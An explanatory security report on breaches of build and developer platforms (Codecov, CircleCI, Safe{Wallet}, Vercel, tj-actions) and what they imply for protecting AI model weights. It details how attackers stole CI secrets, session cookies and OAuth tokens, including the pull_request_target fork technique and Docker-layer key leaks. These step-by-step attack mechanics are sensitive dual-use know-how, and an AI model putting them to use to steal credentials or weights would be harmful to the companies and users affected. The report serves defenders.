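# Breaches of Shared Build and Developer Platforms, and What They Mean for the Security of AI Model Weights

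## What are shared build services, and why do they hold so many credentials?

A shared build service is an outside company or platform that automatically tests, builds and releases other companies' software, or supplies tools that run during that work. GitHub Actions, GitLab, CircleCI and Travis CI are well-known examples. Programmers call the process CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). The US security agencies NSA and CISA define both terms in *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023). In continuous integration, developers frequently merge their changes into one central repository, where automated builds and tests run. A build converts source code into a program that a computer can run. Continuous delivery then moves the result to a testing or staging system, and some companies automatically release every change to customers.

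The services are very large. GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting site GitHub, handled about three times as many jobs each day in late 2025 (71 million) as in early 2024 (23 million), according to GitHub. Kyle Daigle, the company's chief operating officer, said it was used for 500 million minutes a week in 2023 and 1 billion in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In one week of April 2026, use had already reached 2.1 billion minutes before the week ended.

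A job that downloads private code, publishes a library or updates a live website has to prove to another system that it is allowed to, and nobody is present to type a password. The company therefore stores the password, key or token, called a secret, with the build service in advance. A build service with thousands of customers ends up holding secrets that give access to thousands of companies' code, databases and cloud accounts, and attackers have repeatedly targeted those secrets since 2021. A company that develops AI has to worry that an attacker could use one of them to reach its model weights, either directly or in several steps.

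### One code change, from laptop to production

Suppose a developer uses a laptop to fix a bug in a web service, then sends the change to the company's repository on GitHub, the shared store of the code and its history. GitHub accepts the change because the laptop presents a credential, typically an SSH key (a cryptographic key stored in a file) or a personal access token.

When the change arrives, GitHub starts a workflow, which is defined by a file in the repository that lists which steps to run, when to run them and which secrets to supply. GitHub creates a new access token, the GITHUB_TOKEN, for each job in the workflow. The token covers only that repository and expires when the job ends.

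The job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub normally provides a new virtual machine in a Microsoft or Amazon data center, with common tools already installed, but companies can also connect their own machines. The runner copies the repository, using the GITHUB_TOKEN, and then fetches whatever else the build needs. This includes GitHub Actions in the narrower sense, which are reusable steps, often written by strangers, that a workflow downloads and runs. It also includes libraries from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. If the company keeps private libraries, the job needs a registry token to read them. The tests may need the password to a test database. Outside tools need credentials too. For example, a sample workflow in Microsoft's *Create encrypted secrets* gives a security scanner a token that many repositories in the organization can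 share.

When the tests pass, the job publishes the result. It uploads a library to a package registry using a publishing token. A web service more often goes to a container store as an image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. The store requires its own password or token. Finally, a deployment job uses a cloud access key to have the company's cloud provider replace the old version with the new one. That key is often the most valuable of these credentials, since it may give access to the production system and the data stored alongside it.

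So this small fix used the developer's own credential and six more secrets, and all six passed through a runner.

How many jobs can use a secret depends on where a company stores it. GitHub lets customers attach a secret to one repository, to a deployment environment such as "production", or to the whole organization. An organization-level secret saves work because one update takes effect everywhere, but it also makes the same key available to many workflows. GitHub's *Secrets* says that a company can require a reviewer to approve a job before the job gets an environment's secrets. Repository secrets are less protected, because anyone who can write to the repository can read all of them, according to GitHub's guidance on secure use.

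### Why every tool in the job can usually read the secrets

Encryption protects a secret in storage, but a job needs the decrypted password to log in to a registry. *Triaging Runner.Worker Memory Read*, a guide from StepSecurity, which sells protection for runners, explains that GitHub's runner program decrypts the job's secrets into its own memory, and any process that can read that memory can take them.

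From there the workflow usually passes a secret to a step as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. GitHub prefers this to writing the secret on the command line, because other users of the machine may be able to see command lines and security logs may record them. But programs normally pass their environment on to any program they start, so a test tool that launches a helper also gives it the secret, even if the helper doesn't need it. If a workflow writes the secret into a command script, the runner saves that script to disk, where other programs can find it.

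A careful company can supply each secret only to the step that needs it, which keeps the secret out of the other steps' environments. This does little against a hostile tool that reads the runner's memory or alters a file that a later step will use, because all the steps of a job share one machine, and the machine has no good way to detect that someone has tampered with a test tool.

GitHub's own documents differ on how many secrets one compromised action can take. The secure-use guidance warns that it could reach every secret of the repository. *Compromised runners* says that the runner clears from memory any secret the workflow does not refer to, though a determined attacker can harvest the rest. This narrower account is probably the better guide to a single job, but an attacker who gains write access to the repository can reach all of its secrets.

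Getting the secrets out is then easy. GitHub blanks out secrets in a job's log, but the filter only catches exact matches, so a program can print a secret in altered form. A program can also send the secret over the internet. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) wrote that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound connections. Deleting the virtual machine after each job stops an intruder from lingering, which is an advantage over a company's own long-running machines, but it does little to prevent theft because copying a password takes a fraction of a second.

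Outsiders often propose changes to a public project from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. By default, GitHub withholds stored secrets from the workflows that forks trigger in the ordinary way. Other kinds of trigger give workflows more privileges, and attackers have exploited these triggers.

### Tokens that last and tokens that expire

An access token is a string that lets its holder act as a user or program without logging in. For example, an automated script that publishes a library uses an npm token instead of a maintainer's password. Tokens vary in how much they give access to. A deploy key gives access to one repository, while one of GitHub's older "classic" personal access tokens gives access to every company repository its owner can access, plus the owner's own private ones. GitHub advises never putting a classic token in a workflow.

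A session token, which a browser stores, usually in a cookie, shows that a user has already logged in. It lets a developer who logs in on Monday open the same site on Tuesday without a password. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can also get in without a password, and often without the second login check, because the developer has already passed it. NSA and CISA list browser cookies with passwords, SSH keys and personal tokens among the credentials that attackers steal to enter a code repository.

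Short-lived credentials are meant to reduce the number of permanent keys that build services store. Instead of storing a permanent cloud key, the company tells its cloud provider which repositories and workflows to trust. When a job starts, the build service issues a signed statement of which workflow is running, the provider checks it, and the job receives a key that expires within minutes or hours. This exchange uses a standard called OpenID Connect. A deployment job might get a one-hour key to update one website, leaving no permanent key in GitHub's store to steal. Package registries offer a similar arrangement called trusted publishing. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from CI/CD the "number one thing" that customers can do against these attacks.

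The advice is sound, but a hostile tool inside the job can use a short-lived credential before it expires, and an attacker can automate the process so that theft and use happen almost at once. Expiry helps most when the attacker copies a stored secret or wants to return later.

After someone steals a long-lived secret, its owner can rotate it (replace it with a new one) and revoke it (make the old one stop working). If a company rotates a secret but forgets to revoke the old one, the thief's copy still works.

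### Tags, commit hashes and provenance

Workflows name the actions they download, and the form of the name can affect which code they get. *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026), an internal rule made public by the web development firm Lullabot, compares two forms. The first, `actions/checkout@v4`, uses the tag "v4", a readable label that the action's owner can normally move to different code. The second ends in a commit hash, a 40-character string beginning with `3df4ab11` that serves as a fingerprint of one exact state of the code.

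The runner looks up the tag each time the job runs. If an attacker takes over the action's repository and moves "v4" to malicious code, every workflow that names "v4" will run that code the next time it starts, even if the customer changes nothing. A workflow that names the hash keeps running the old code, because the attacker would have to construct different code with the same hash, which is very hard. Programmers call naming the hash "pinning", and administrators have been able to require it since August 2025 (GitHub, 2025).

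Many projects still use tags because they are convenient and bring in bug fixes automatically. Pinning by hash has gaps as well. Even if a workflow pins every action it uses, those actions may download others by tag, so the workflow can still run code that changes. GitHub concedes that these nested dependencies remain hard to see. Its automatic alerts about vulnerable actions also skip those pinned by hash. And a team that pins a version after an attacker has altered it will keep running the altered code.

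Provenance is a signed record of which source code and which build process produced a given piece of finished software. For example, the record for version 2.3 of a library might name a commit in the company's repository and GitHub Actions as the builder. A fake version 2.3 that a thief uploaded from a laptop would lack a matching record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, sets increasingly strict standards for these records. Provenance can help reveal tampering if someone checks the records, but it does little to protect secrets. If a hostile tool copies every password during a job that then builds the right program from the right source, the provenance record can still be accurate.

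### Three positions an attacker can take

Attackers have reached customers' secrets from three different positions, and a defense that works against one may be useless against another.

An attacker can alter a tool that a vendor distributes so that it collects secrets from the build jobs that routinely download it. CNCF's *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool* records that this happened in 2021 to the upload script of Codecov, a company whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers are at risk if their jobs ran the tool while it was altered. They can protect themselves by checking what they download and by giving the job fewer secrets.

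An attacker can also break into the build service itself and copy the secrets customers have stored there, as happened to CircleCI in 2022–23. A customer can lose a key this way even if it runs no jobs during the intrusion. Pinning doesn't help, because the customer's workflow never runs any bad code. Customers can limit the damage by storing few long-lived credentials and revoking those quickly after a breach.

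The attacker can also hijack something the build job trusts, such as a small action, a library or a maintainer's account, without breaching the vendor. The build service then works as designed but runs the attacker's code. In March 2025, attackers used this method to make the popular action tj-actions/changed-files steal secrets. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets. Pinning the dependency to a hash from before the hijack is a good defense here.

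An attacker can move from one of these positions to another. A publishing token stolen from one company's runner lets the thief alter a library that another company uses, and a developer's session token can give access to a vendor's internal systems. An attacker may therefore hold a secret that matters to a company they have had no direct contact with.

### Why stolen model weights cannot be recovered

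Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they contain the result of all the computing, data and research that went into training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief skips that expense and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas its know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. The files are also very large, up to terabytes according to RAND, so copying them is easier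 to notice than copying a password. But a lab can't revoke stolen weights the way a server's owner can revoke a stolen token within a minute. The weights run on the thief's own machines, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the thief can pass on further copies. By 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral.

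## How did one altered script expose Codecov's customers in 2021?

In early 2021 an attacker altered a script that customers of Codecov, a test-coverage company, routinely downloaded during their build jobs. For two months, the altered versions sent those customers' passwords and keys to an outside server. The attacker got in with a storage key that Codecov had accidentally published.

The script was the Bash Uploader. After a customer's tests finished, it detected which build service it was running on, gathered the test reports and sent them to Codecov. Codecov's documentation page *Bash Uploader* gave customers a one-line command that downloaded the latest version and ran it immediately. Anyone who could change the file in Codecov's storage could therefore run their own code in the next build job of every customer who used that command.

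### The key in the public image

Codecov also offered a version of its service that customers could run on their own servers, and distributed it publicly as a Docker image. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* traces the breach to an intermediate layer of that image, from which the attacker extracted a key to the company's Google Cloud Storage.

Docker builds an image by following a list of commands. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) explains that Docker saves the changes these commands make to files as layers, stacked on top of each other. Suppose one command copies in a folder that contains a password file, and the next deletes that file. The earlier layer is read-only, so Docker can't remove the file from it. Instead, Docker puts a marker in the new layer to hide the file, as its *OverlayFS storage driver* documentation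 describes.

Anyone who downloads the image receives all its layers and can unpack the earlier layer to find the password, even though it doesn't appear in the running program's files. Truffle Security's *How Secrets Leak Out of Docker Images* demonstrates this with a test image. The file holding a cloud key was missing from the running program, but the company's scanner found the key in a lower layer.

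Codecov blamed an error in how it created its images, but didn't say which command had put the key in them or how long the key had been public.

The mistake is common. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 8.5% of the 337,171 images they analyzed from Docker Hub, the main public store, and thousands of other internet-accessible registries. In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) scanned Docker Hub images layer by layer to catch files that a later command had deleted. They confirmed that 199 of the credentials they found still worked, including 81 for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic.

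### One added line and four delivery routes

The attacker used the storage key to replace the script with a modified copy. *Breaking Down the Codecov Attack* (Stoler, 2021) says the copy was about 1,900 lines long, one of which the attacker had added. That line sent all the environment variables available to the script, along with the address of the customer's code repository, to an outside server. It ran silently, and if the transmission failed, the job continued as usual.

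Because workflows usually pass secrets this way, the line could capture cloud keys, registry tokens and database passwords. The attacker could tell from the repository address which project these credentials belonged to. Stoler took the inclusion of the address as a sign that the attacker was mainly interested in GitHub.

Codecov said in its *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) that it was confident the attacker had made no other change to the script. If so, the theft was narrower than it could have been, because the added line didn't search the runner's memory or disk. Customers who gave their deployment key only to the deployment step would have kept it from the attacker.

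The altered script reached customers by four routes. Some jobs ran the download command directly. Others used one of three Codecov components that ran the script for them: the GitHub Action, the Orb for CircleCI, or the Step for Bitrise, a build service for mobile apps. A CircleCI spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive (2021) that the breach had affected the Orb, which Codecov supplies and maintains. The attacker didn't need to break into CircleCI, GitHub or Bitrise.

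Pinning the GitHub Action to one commit hash would probably not have protected a customer. If the action fetched the newest script each time it ran, the customer still got the attacker's line.

Codecov users who sent their reports with the Ruby or npm uploader were safe because those uploaders contained separate code and never called the Bash script. The key had leaked from the image made for customers who ran Codecov on their own servers, but those customers were also very unlikely to be affected because their jobs normally fetched the script from their own installation.

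### From January 31 to April 15

Codecov's investigation dated the first alteration to January 31, 2021. Between then and April 1, Codecov counted 108 separate periods when the script was altered, averaging at most about 13 hours each. The company didn't explain the gaps, but its own frequent updates may have overwritten the attacker's version, which the attacker then had to restore. Because of the gaps, a customer who ran a single job in February may have received a clean script, but one who ran jobs all day for two months almost certainly received the altered version at least once.

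Rapid7's *Securing the Supply Chain* (2021) adds details about the servers that received the stolen data, based on the security company's regular internet scans. The attacker set up the first server around February 1 and made it redirect visitors to Codecov's own website, so that an administrator who looked up the address might think it harmless. The redirect had disappeared by February 22. Around March 7 the attacker began using a second server, which imitated Codecov's Google Cloud setup more closely. Rapid7 last saw it on April 1.

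That morning a customer reported that the script didn't match its published checksum. Codecov removed the added line and began to investigate, but it didn't tell its customers until April 15. It said it had needed the time to get accurate information. Meanwhile it replaced its own keys and worked with outside forensic analysts and federal investigators.

Codecov knew on April 1 that somebody had tampered with the script. An early warning might have been vague or wrong, but a short notice telling customers to replace every secret in their build jobs would have been useful even without a full account. Cleaning the script prevented new thefts, but the attacker could go on using the secrets already stolen for two more weeks, while their owners had no reason to revoke them.

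On April 29, Codecov published the addresses of the attacker's servers and began showing individual customers the names of variables that had probably leaked. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then urged all Codecov users to review the new information and told affected users to replace their credentials and reissue any certificates the attacker might have obtained (*Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise*, 2021).

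### How the checksum gave the attacker away

A checksum is a string computed from a file's contents. Like a commit hash for a repository, it changes whenever the contents change. Codecov published the correct checksums for each version of the Bash Uploader in its GitHub repository, while customers downloaded the script itself from Codecov's website.

*Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021), published three weeks after the disclosure, set out how Codecov's customers could make the comparison. A job first saves the script without running it, then calculates its checksum, fetches the published value for that version from GitHub, and compares the two. If they differ, the job should stop.

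The comparison worked because the script and its checksum were stored in different places. The stolen key gave access to Codecov's cloud storage, and nothing suggests that it also gave access to the GitHub repository. If the attacker had been able to replace the published checksum too, the two values would have matched, and Stoler thought the theft might have continued indefinitely. Rapid7 recommends that vendors always store checksums separately from the files, so that an attacker has to break into two systems.

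Nobody has published a count of the customers who made this check, but the slow discovery suggests that very few did. Thousands of companies used the tool, and it was altered on and off for two months before one of them reported a mismatch. Cloudsmith's *Thoughts On the Codecov Breach* also attributes the delay to how few customers checked.

Customers who skipped the checksum check probably did so mainly for convenience. The standard command was one short line that ran the script before anyone could inspect it. The check took several lines, and older versions of the checksum program needed a different form of it. Codecov also updated the script often, so a customer couldn't save one correct checksum and use it for years.

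Codecov was also partly responsible. It admitted in the post-mortem that it hadn't fully or properly documented the procedure. About two months after the breach, Codecov acknowledged that not all of its integrations with other vendors had been running the check either. Codecov's *Releases*, the version history of its GitHub Action, shows that the action gained checksum verification only in version 1.4.0. A customer who relied on the official component could reasonably have assumed that it verified its downloads.

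After the disclosure, the Python programming language's own build jobs were still downloading and running the script without checking it, as Stinner (2021) pointed out on April 29 in *Code coverage on the CI*.

### How many customers lost secrets?

Most press reports gave a figure of 29,000, and GitGuardian's *Codecov supply chain breach* gives 23,000, but neither is a count of victims. The first figure is the size of Codecov's customer base, which the company put at more than 29,000 enterprises, according to SecurityWeek's *Codecov Bash Uploader Dev Tool Compromised in Supply Chain Hack*.

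To lose a secret, a customer had to run the script through one of the four routes, during one of the 108 windows, without checking it first. The runner also had to be able to reach the attacker's server, and the script's environment had to contain something worth stealing. Sampaio's *codecov* (2021), a bug report from the software company Red Hat, records that some of the company's own systems did not meet these last two conditions. Its internal build system had no outbound internet access, so the script couldn't have sent anything directly from there. Another project ran Codecov in a GitHub Actions job, but the job contained no added secrets.

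The public doesn't know how many customers' jobs ran the altered script. Codecov emailed the users it believed were affected, so it must have had at least a rough list, but SecurityWeek reported that it didn't say how many there were. Codecov also said that its list of stolen variables was incomplete. Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) gives the best indication of scale, citing unnamed investigators who said the hackers went on to access hundreds of customers' networks. If they were right, hundreds is the minimum number of customers whose jobs ran the script, since the hackers may not have used everything it collected.

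### What Codecov changed

Codecov revoked the stolen key and replaced its other production keys. It removed the old versions of its public images from Docker Hub and rebuilt the images without intermediate layers that contained sensitive files. It did this either by merging the layers into one, known as squashing, or by building the program in a separate stage and copying only the finished result into the public image.

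Codecov also set up alerts for any change to the script in cloud storage. This was perhaps the most valuable remedy, because an alert could have exposed the attacker on the first day without any effort by customers. The company improved its instructions for checking the script and made its GitHub Action, Orb and Step check it automatically. It wrote an internal tool to track where each key came from and where it was used, and advertised its first two dedicated security jobs.

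Codecov had already been developing a replacement for the Bash Uploader and released a test version about two months after the breach. The new uploader was a digitally signed program, and Codecov announced that the old script would stop working on February 1, 2022. A signature lets customers confirm who issued a file, but like a checksum, it offers no protection if nobody verifies it. Rapid7 also warned that attackers have stolen signing keys from servers and used them to forge valid signatures. Automatic verification in the official components therefore matters more than the signature itself. Customers still had to decide how many secrets the uploader could access.

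### What is known of the attacker

Codecov said it couldn't determine conclusively who was responsible. It published the address someone had used to modify the script, the two addresses that received the data, and others less certainly connected to the attack. Rapid7 found that two domain names ending in .ru pointed to the first server. This is weak evidence of a Russian attacker, because anyone can rent or hijack a server, and Rapid7 presumed that the server's owner had noticed the redirect and removed it.

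The FBI would neither confirm nor deny to Cybersecurity Dive that it was investigating. *Codecov incident* (2021), a database entry that the security company Wiz last edited in June 2024, still lists the attacker as unknown. The published facts only partly support GitGuardian's description of the attackers as "very sophisticated". The attacker disguised the servers with some care and kept the operation going for two months, but the break-in required only a key that anyone could download and one extra line in a script that few people checked.

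## How did malware on one laptop open CircleCI's store of customer secrets?

In December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop at the build service CircleCI stole a session token, the browser's proof that a user has completed a login. An attacker used the token from another computer to get into the company's production systems. The attacker then copied customers' secrets in bulk from the company's databases, rather than collecting them job by job as Codecov's attacker had.

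### From the laptop to the databases

In its *Incident report for January 4, 2023*, CircleCI dated the infection to December 16. Its antivirus software missed the malware. The company didn't say how the malware got onto the laptop, but the files it later told customers to look for, such as PTX-Player.dmg, were in Mac formats.

The malware stole the cookie for the engineer's single sign-on session. Single sign-on lets an employee log in once and then open many of the company's internal applications, so the cookie let the attacker impersonate the engineer remotely in more than one system. The engineer's regular duties included creating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could create them too.

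The attacker explored CircleCI's systems on December 19. On December 22, six days after the infection, the attacker copied data, including customers' environment variables, tokens and keys, from some of the company's databases. CircleCI found no sign of the attacker in its production systems after that day.

### Why two-factor login and encryption didn't help

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, protected only the engineer's login, so a better second factor would have made no difference. Security researcher Helme (2026) explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that after login, the cookie is the only proof of identity, however strong the login was.

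CircleCI had encrypted the stolen data in storage ("at rest"), which protects against someone who steals a disk or a backup. But its running programs needed the decryption keys to serve build jobs, and the attacker extracted the keys from a running process. These keys protected the data of many customers, whereas a malicious tool that reads a build runner's memory usually gets the secrets of one job.

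CircleCI said only that the attacker could "potentially" read the encrypted data. The attacker probably did read some of it, since an outsider had at least one customer's token by late December. Keeping the keys in separate hardware that never releases them would have made them harder to copy, but an attacker who controlled a program allowed to use that hardware could still have used it to decrypt the data.

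### The first alert and the warning

On December 29 a customer told CircleCI about suspicious activity involving GitHub OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act in their account on another. CircleCI's customers used it to let CircleCI fetch their code from GitHub. On December 30 CircleCI learned that an outsider had obtained this customer's OAuth token.

CircleCI began rotating all its customers' GitHub OAuth tokens on December 31, before it knew whether anyone else was affected. GitHub limits how many requests a program can make in a given time, and the work lasted until January 7 even though GitHub raised the limit.

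By January 4, 2023, investigators had traced the intrusion to the laptop. CircleCI shut off the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC that day, 19 days after the infection. Two hours later, it shut off access to production for nearly all other employees. That evening, California time, it warned customers in an email, reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach*, to "immediately rotate any and all secrets stored in CircleCI."

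CircleCI responded much better than Codecov, which had waited two weeks after discovering the tampering to tell customers. CircleCI warned its customers six days after the first alert, telling them all to replace all their secrets before it had a full account of what happened. But the attacker had held the secrets for 13 days by then. In the email, CircleCI asked customers to check their logs from December 21, and in its later report it moved that date back to December 16 as a precaution.

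CircleCI could revoke the tokens for its own service, and it worked with GitHub and Atlassian to replace the ones that gave access to customers' code. It couldn't change a customer's database password or cloud key. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, helped it notify the owners of affected AWS tokens, which took until January 12, but customers had to replace those tokens themselves, and this could be slow. The UK Ministry of Justice, which used CircleCI to deploy applications to its shared cloud platform, declared an incident on January 5 and finished the repair on February 1, according to its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023).

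Some customers evidently didn't know what they had stored. CircleCI released a script that listed their secrets, and added a date field that let them confirm they had replaced a shared one. By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of intrusions into their other systems. The true number may be higher, because CircleCI couldn't see whether someone had used a stolen key elsewhere.

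### Safe{Wallet}, 2025: a session that expired every 12 hours

A theft in February 2025 shows how attackers can get around an obvious remedy, expiring sessions sooner. Safe{Wallet} provides software that lets several people jointly approve cryptocurrency transfers. On February 4, attackers infected a Safe developer's Mac, probably by persuading the developer to run a fake stock-trading program, and stole session tokens for the company's AWS account. They got into the account the next day.

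Safe required a new two-factor check every 12 hours. According to Heise's *Billion-dollar coup*, the attackers took over the developer's active sessions, probably with the malware on the laptop, and had to schedule their work around the developer's hours. The 12-hour limit hindered them, but as long as the laptop stayed infected, each new login by the developer gave them another session.

They also tried to register their own second-factor device on the developer's account, which could have made them less dependent on the laptop, but the attempt failed. *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security company Elastic, attributes the failure to an AWS rule that such changes require proof of a multi-factor login.

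About two weeks after the infection, the attackers still had enough access to alter Safe's web application. They used the altered version against one customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose staff approved a transfer that the attackers had secretly changed. On February 21 Bybit lost about 400,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a group linked to the North Korean state.

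### Vercel, 2026: a stolen permission

Vercel builds and hosts customers' websites and stores the environment variables those sites need. In April 2026 it disclosed a breach that had a similar result to CircleCI's but began at another company, Context.ai.

Context.ai had offered an office tool whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). This gave the tool an OAuth token for the employee's Google Workspace account, which contains company email and documents. An attacker broke into Context.ai's cloud systems in March and appears to have used this token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

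*Vercel April 2026 security incident* (Vercel, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted variables that customers had not marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading the value later. Vercel's name for these variables, "non-sensitive", is misleading because they could include database passwords and signing keys. As at CircleCI, encryption didn't protect the data once the attacker had entered a system that could decrypt it.

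The Context.ai breach may itself have begun with malware on an employee's computer. Researchers at Hudson Rock told CyberScoop that Lumma Stealer, which steals saved passwords and session cookies, had infected the machine in February, after the employee searched for ways to cheat in the game Roblox.

Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March and shut down the affected systems, but it learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken its users' tokens. A timeline by the security company Trend Micro includes one Vercel customer's report that OpenAI warned them about a leaked API key on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement. If the key came from Vercel, outsiders noticed the stolen credentials first, as they had at CircleCI.

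In all three cases the attacker avoided the company's login checks by stealing a credential that an employee had obtained by passing them. The employee's access rights then determined what the attacker could do. The CircleCI engineer could create production tokens, and the Safe developer could change systems on AWS. Antivirus software on Vercel's laptops couldn't have detected the theft of the employee's token, because the token was stored on Context.ai's servers. Vercel could have prevented that breach by restricting which outside tools its employees could connect to their work accounts.

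Infected devices remain a serious problem even for the largest developer platforms. In May 2026, attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a poisoned code editor extension, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026).

### Sessions bound to one device

A browser can make a stolen cookie almost useless by repeatedly proving that it is still running on the computer where the user logged in. Google developed a system for this, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), and is working with Microsoft and others to make it an open web standard.

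When the user logs in to a site that supports DBSC, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module on Windows or the Secure Enclave on a Mac, and no program can export it. The site receives the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. Before the cookie expires, the site sends the browser a string of characters to sign. The browser signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key and issues a new cookie, all without the user noticing.

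A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires, perhaps five minutes later, but can't renew it. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue that the key has to be in hardware because malware that controls a computer can read any file or memory where the browser keeps its cookies. They report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google has used the system, but give no figures.

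DBSC became publicly available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, and in May Google turned it on there by default for Workspace customers (Google, 2026, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*). Chrome for Mac followed in August (Belfiore, 2026, *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*), and that rollout was still under way in late September. According to *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025, last updated October 2026), Microsoft lists support for DBSC in Edge from version 147, and Apple has announced nothing for Safari.

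Websites have been slower to adopt it. Report URI, a web-security service, began offering DBSC at every login on September 1, 2026. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, believed the site was among the first outside Google to do so in production. DBSC bound 67.7% of its active sessions to a device, but its users are mostly developers and security professionals, so an ordinary site would probably have a different share. The standard was still a draft in September, and Balliauw (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, describes the server support in Microsoft's .NET 11 as experimental.

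DBSC also needs suitable hardware. Report URI tells its users that Chrome logs them in with an ordinary session on machines without it. These users can still log in, but a thief can copy their session cookies.

DBSC would have been more useful against the CircleCI theft than the other two, because the attacker used a browser cookie from a remote location. It would still have needed support from the single sign-on service and the internal applications behind it, because each application may issue its own cookie. Google is still developing a way to keep all those sessions tied to the same device key. DBSC wouldn't have stopped anyone from using the OAuth token stolen from Context.ai, because that token wasn't a browser session. It's unclear whether DBSC would have helped Safe, because nobody has published how the developer obtained or stored the AWS tokens.

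Device binding also can't stop an attacker who works through the infected computer itself, where the browser will renew the cookie as usual. In 2026, attackers took control of a computer belonging to the lead maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published malicious versions despite the maintainer's two-factor login (Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*). Device binding still helps somewhat, because it forces attackers to stay on the machine, where security software has more chances to detect them.

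### Asking again before a sensitive action

A company can also require new proof of identity before a dangerous action, even during a valid session. An engineer might read internal pages with the morning's login but have to touch a hardware security key before creating a production token. After the breach, CircleCI added such checks for the few employees who kept production access, expressly to protect against another stolen session. If CircleCI had required them in December 2022, the attacker might have entered some internal applications but not reached the customer databases.

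Public platforms have moved in this direction, but companies rarely publish such settings, so it's hard to know how many have done so internally. According to VentureBeat, the package registry npm began requiring two-factor login with FIDO, the standard behind security keys and passkeys, and made new publishing tokens expire within seven days.

How well this works depends on how long each approval lasts and what it covers. Safe's 12-hour limit left the attackers most of a working day. A check on each change to the live website would have been a much bigger obstacle. But people tire of frequent prompts, and malware can wait for the user to pass one. Automated jobs can't answer prompts, so their access tokens need other limits.

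### Approval by a second person

An attacker who controls one employee's account can't complete an action that also needs a colleague's approval. If CircleCI had required such approval for production tokens, the colleague could have phoned the engineer to ask about the unexpected request. Google Cloud similarly advises help desks to get approval from an employee's known manager through a separate channel before resetting the employee's credentials, because attackers may already have the employee numbers and managers' names that staff use to identify callers.

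Build services already offer this in some places. GitHub, for example, can require a reviewer to approve a deployment job. Waiting for approval takes time, and a reviewer who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them. Companies also need a way to bypass approval in an emergency when no second person is available, and an attacker may try to use that bypass.

The Safe theft got past two such arrangements. Safe said several people routinely checked changes to its product, yet the attackers' code went live. The attackers may have overwritten a file in cloud storage directly, in which case a review of the source code would not have caught the change. Bybit's transfers also needed several approvers, but all of them relied on the website the attackers had altered. A second approver is much more useful if they can check the request on a system that the first person's account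 can't change.

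## How did hijacked GitHub Actions become secret stealers in 2025 and 2026?

In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action used by more than 23,000 repositories, so that it printed those repositories' secrets in their build logs. A year later, attackers altered Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in a similar way. They then used credentials stolen from one of Trivy's users to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use AI models from many companies. In both cases, the attackers started by stealing access tokens from open-source projects.

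### The token SpotBugs gave up

The attackers reached tj-actions through two other open-source projects. In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues traced the attack back to SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java programs.

On November 28, 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer who was having trouble with a build job gave the job their personal access token. The job's workflow used `pull_request_target`, a trigger that supplies stored secrets even when a change comes from a fork, which is dangerous if the workflow also runs the fork's code. On December 6, the attackers used a fork to propose a change to a file that the workflow ran during the build, so their code ran with access to the token and copied it.

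The attackers left the stolen token unused for three months. It kept working because nobody knew about the theft. On March 11, 2025, they used it to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, that account added a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) containing a malicious workflow, then deleted the branch within about a second. GitHub still ran the workflow, which encrypted all the repository's secrets and saved them in a file for the attackers to download.

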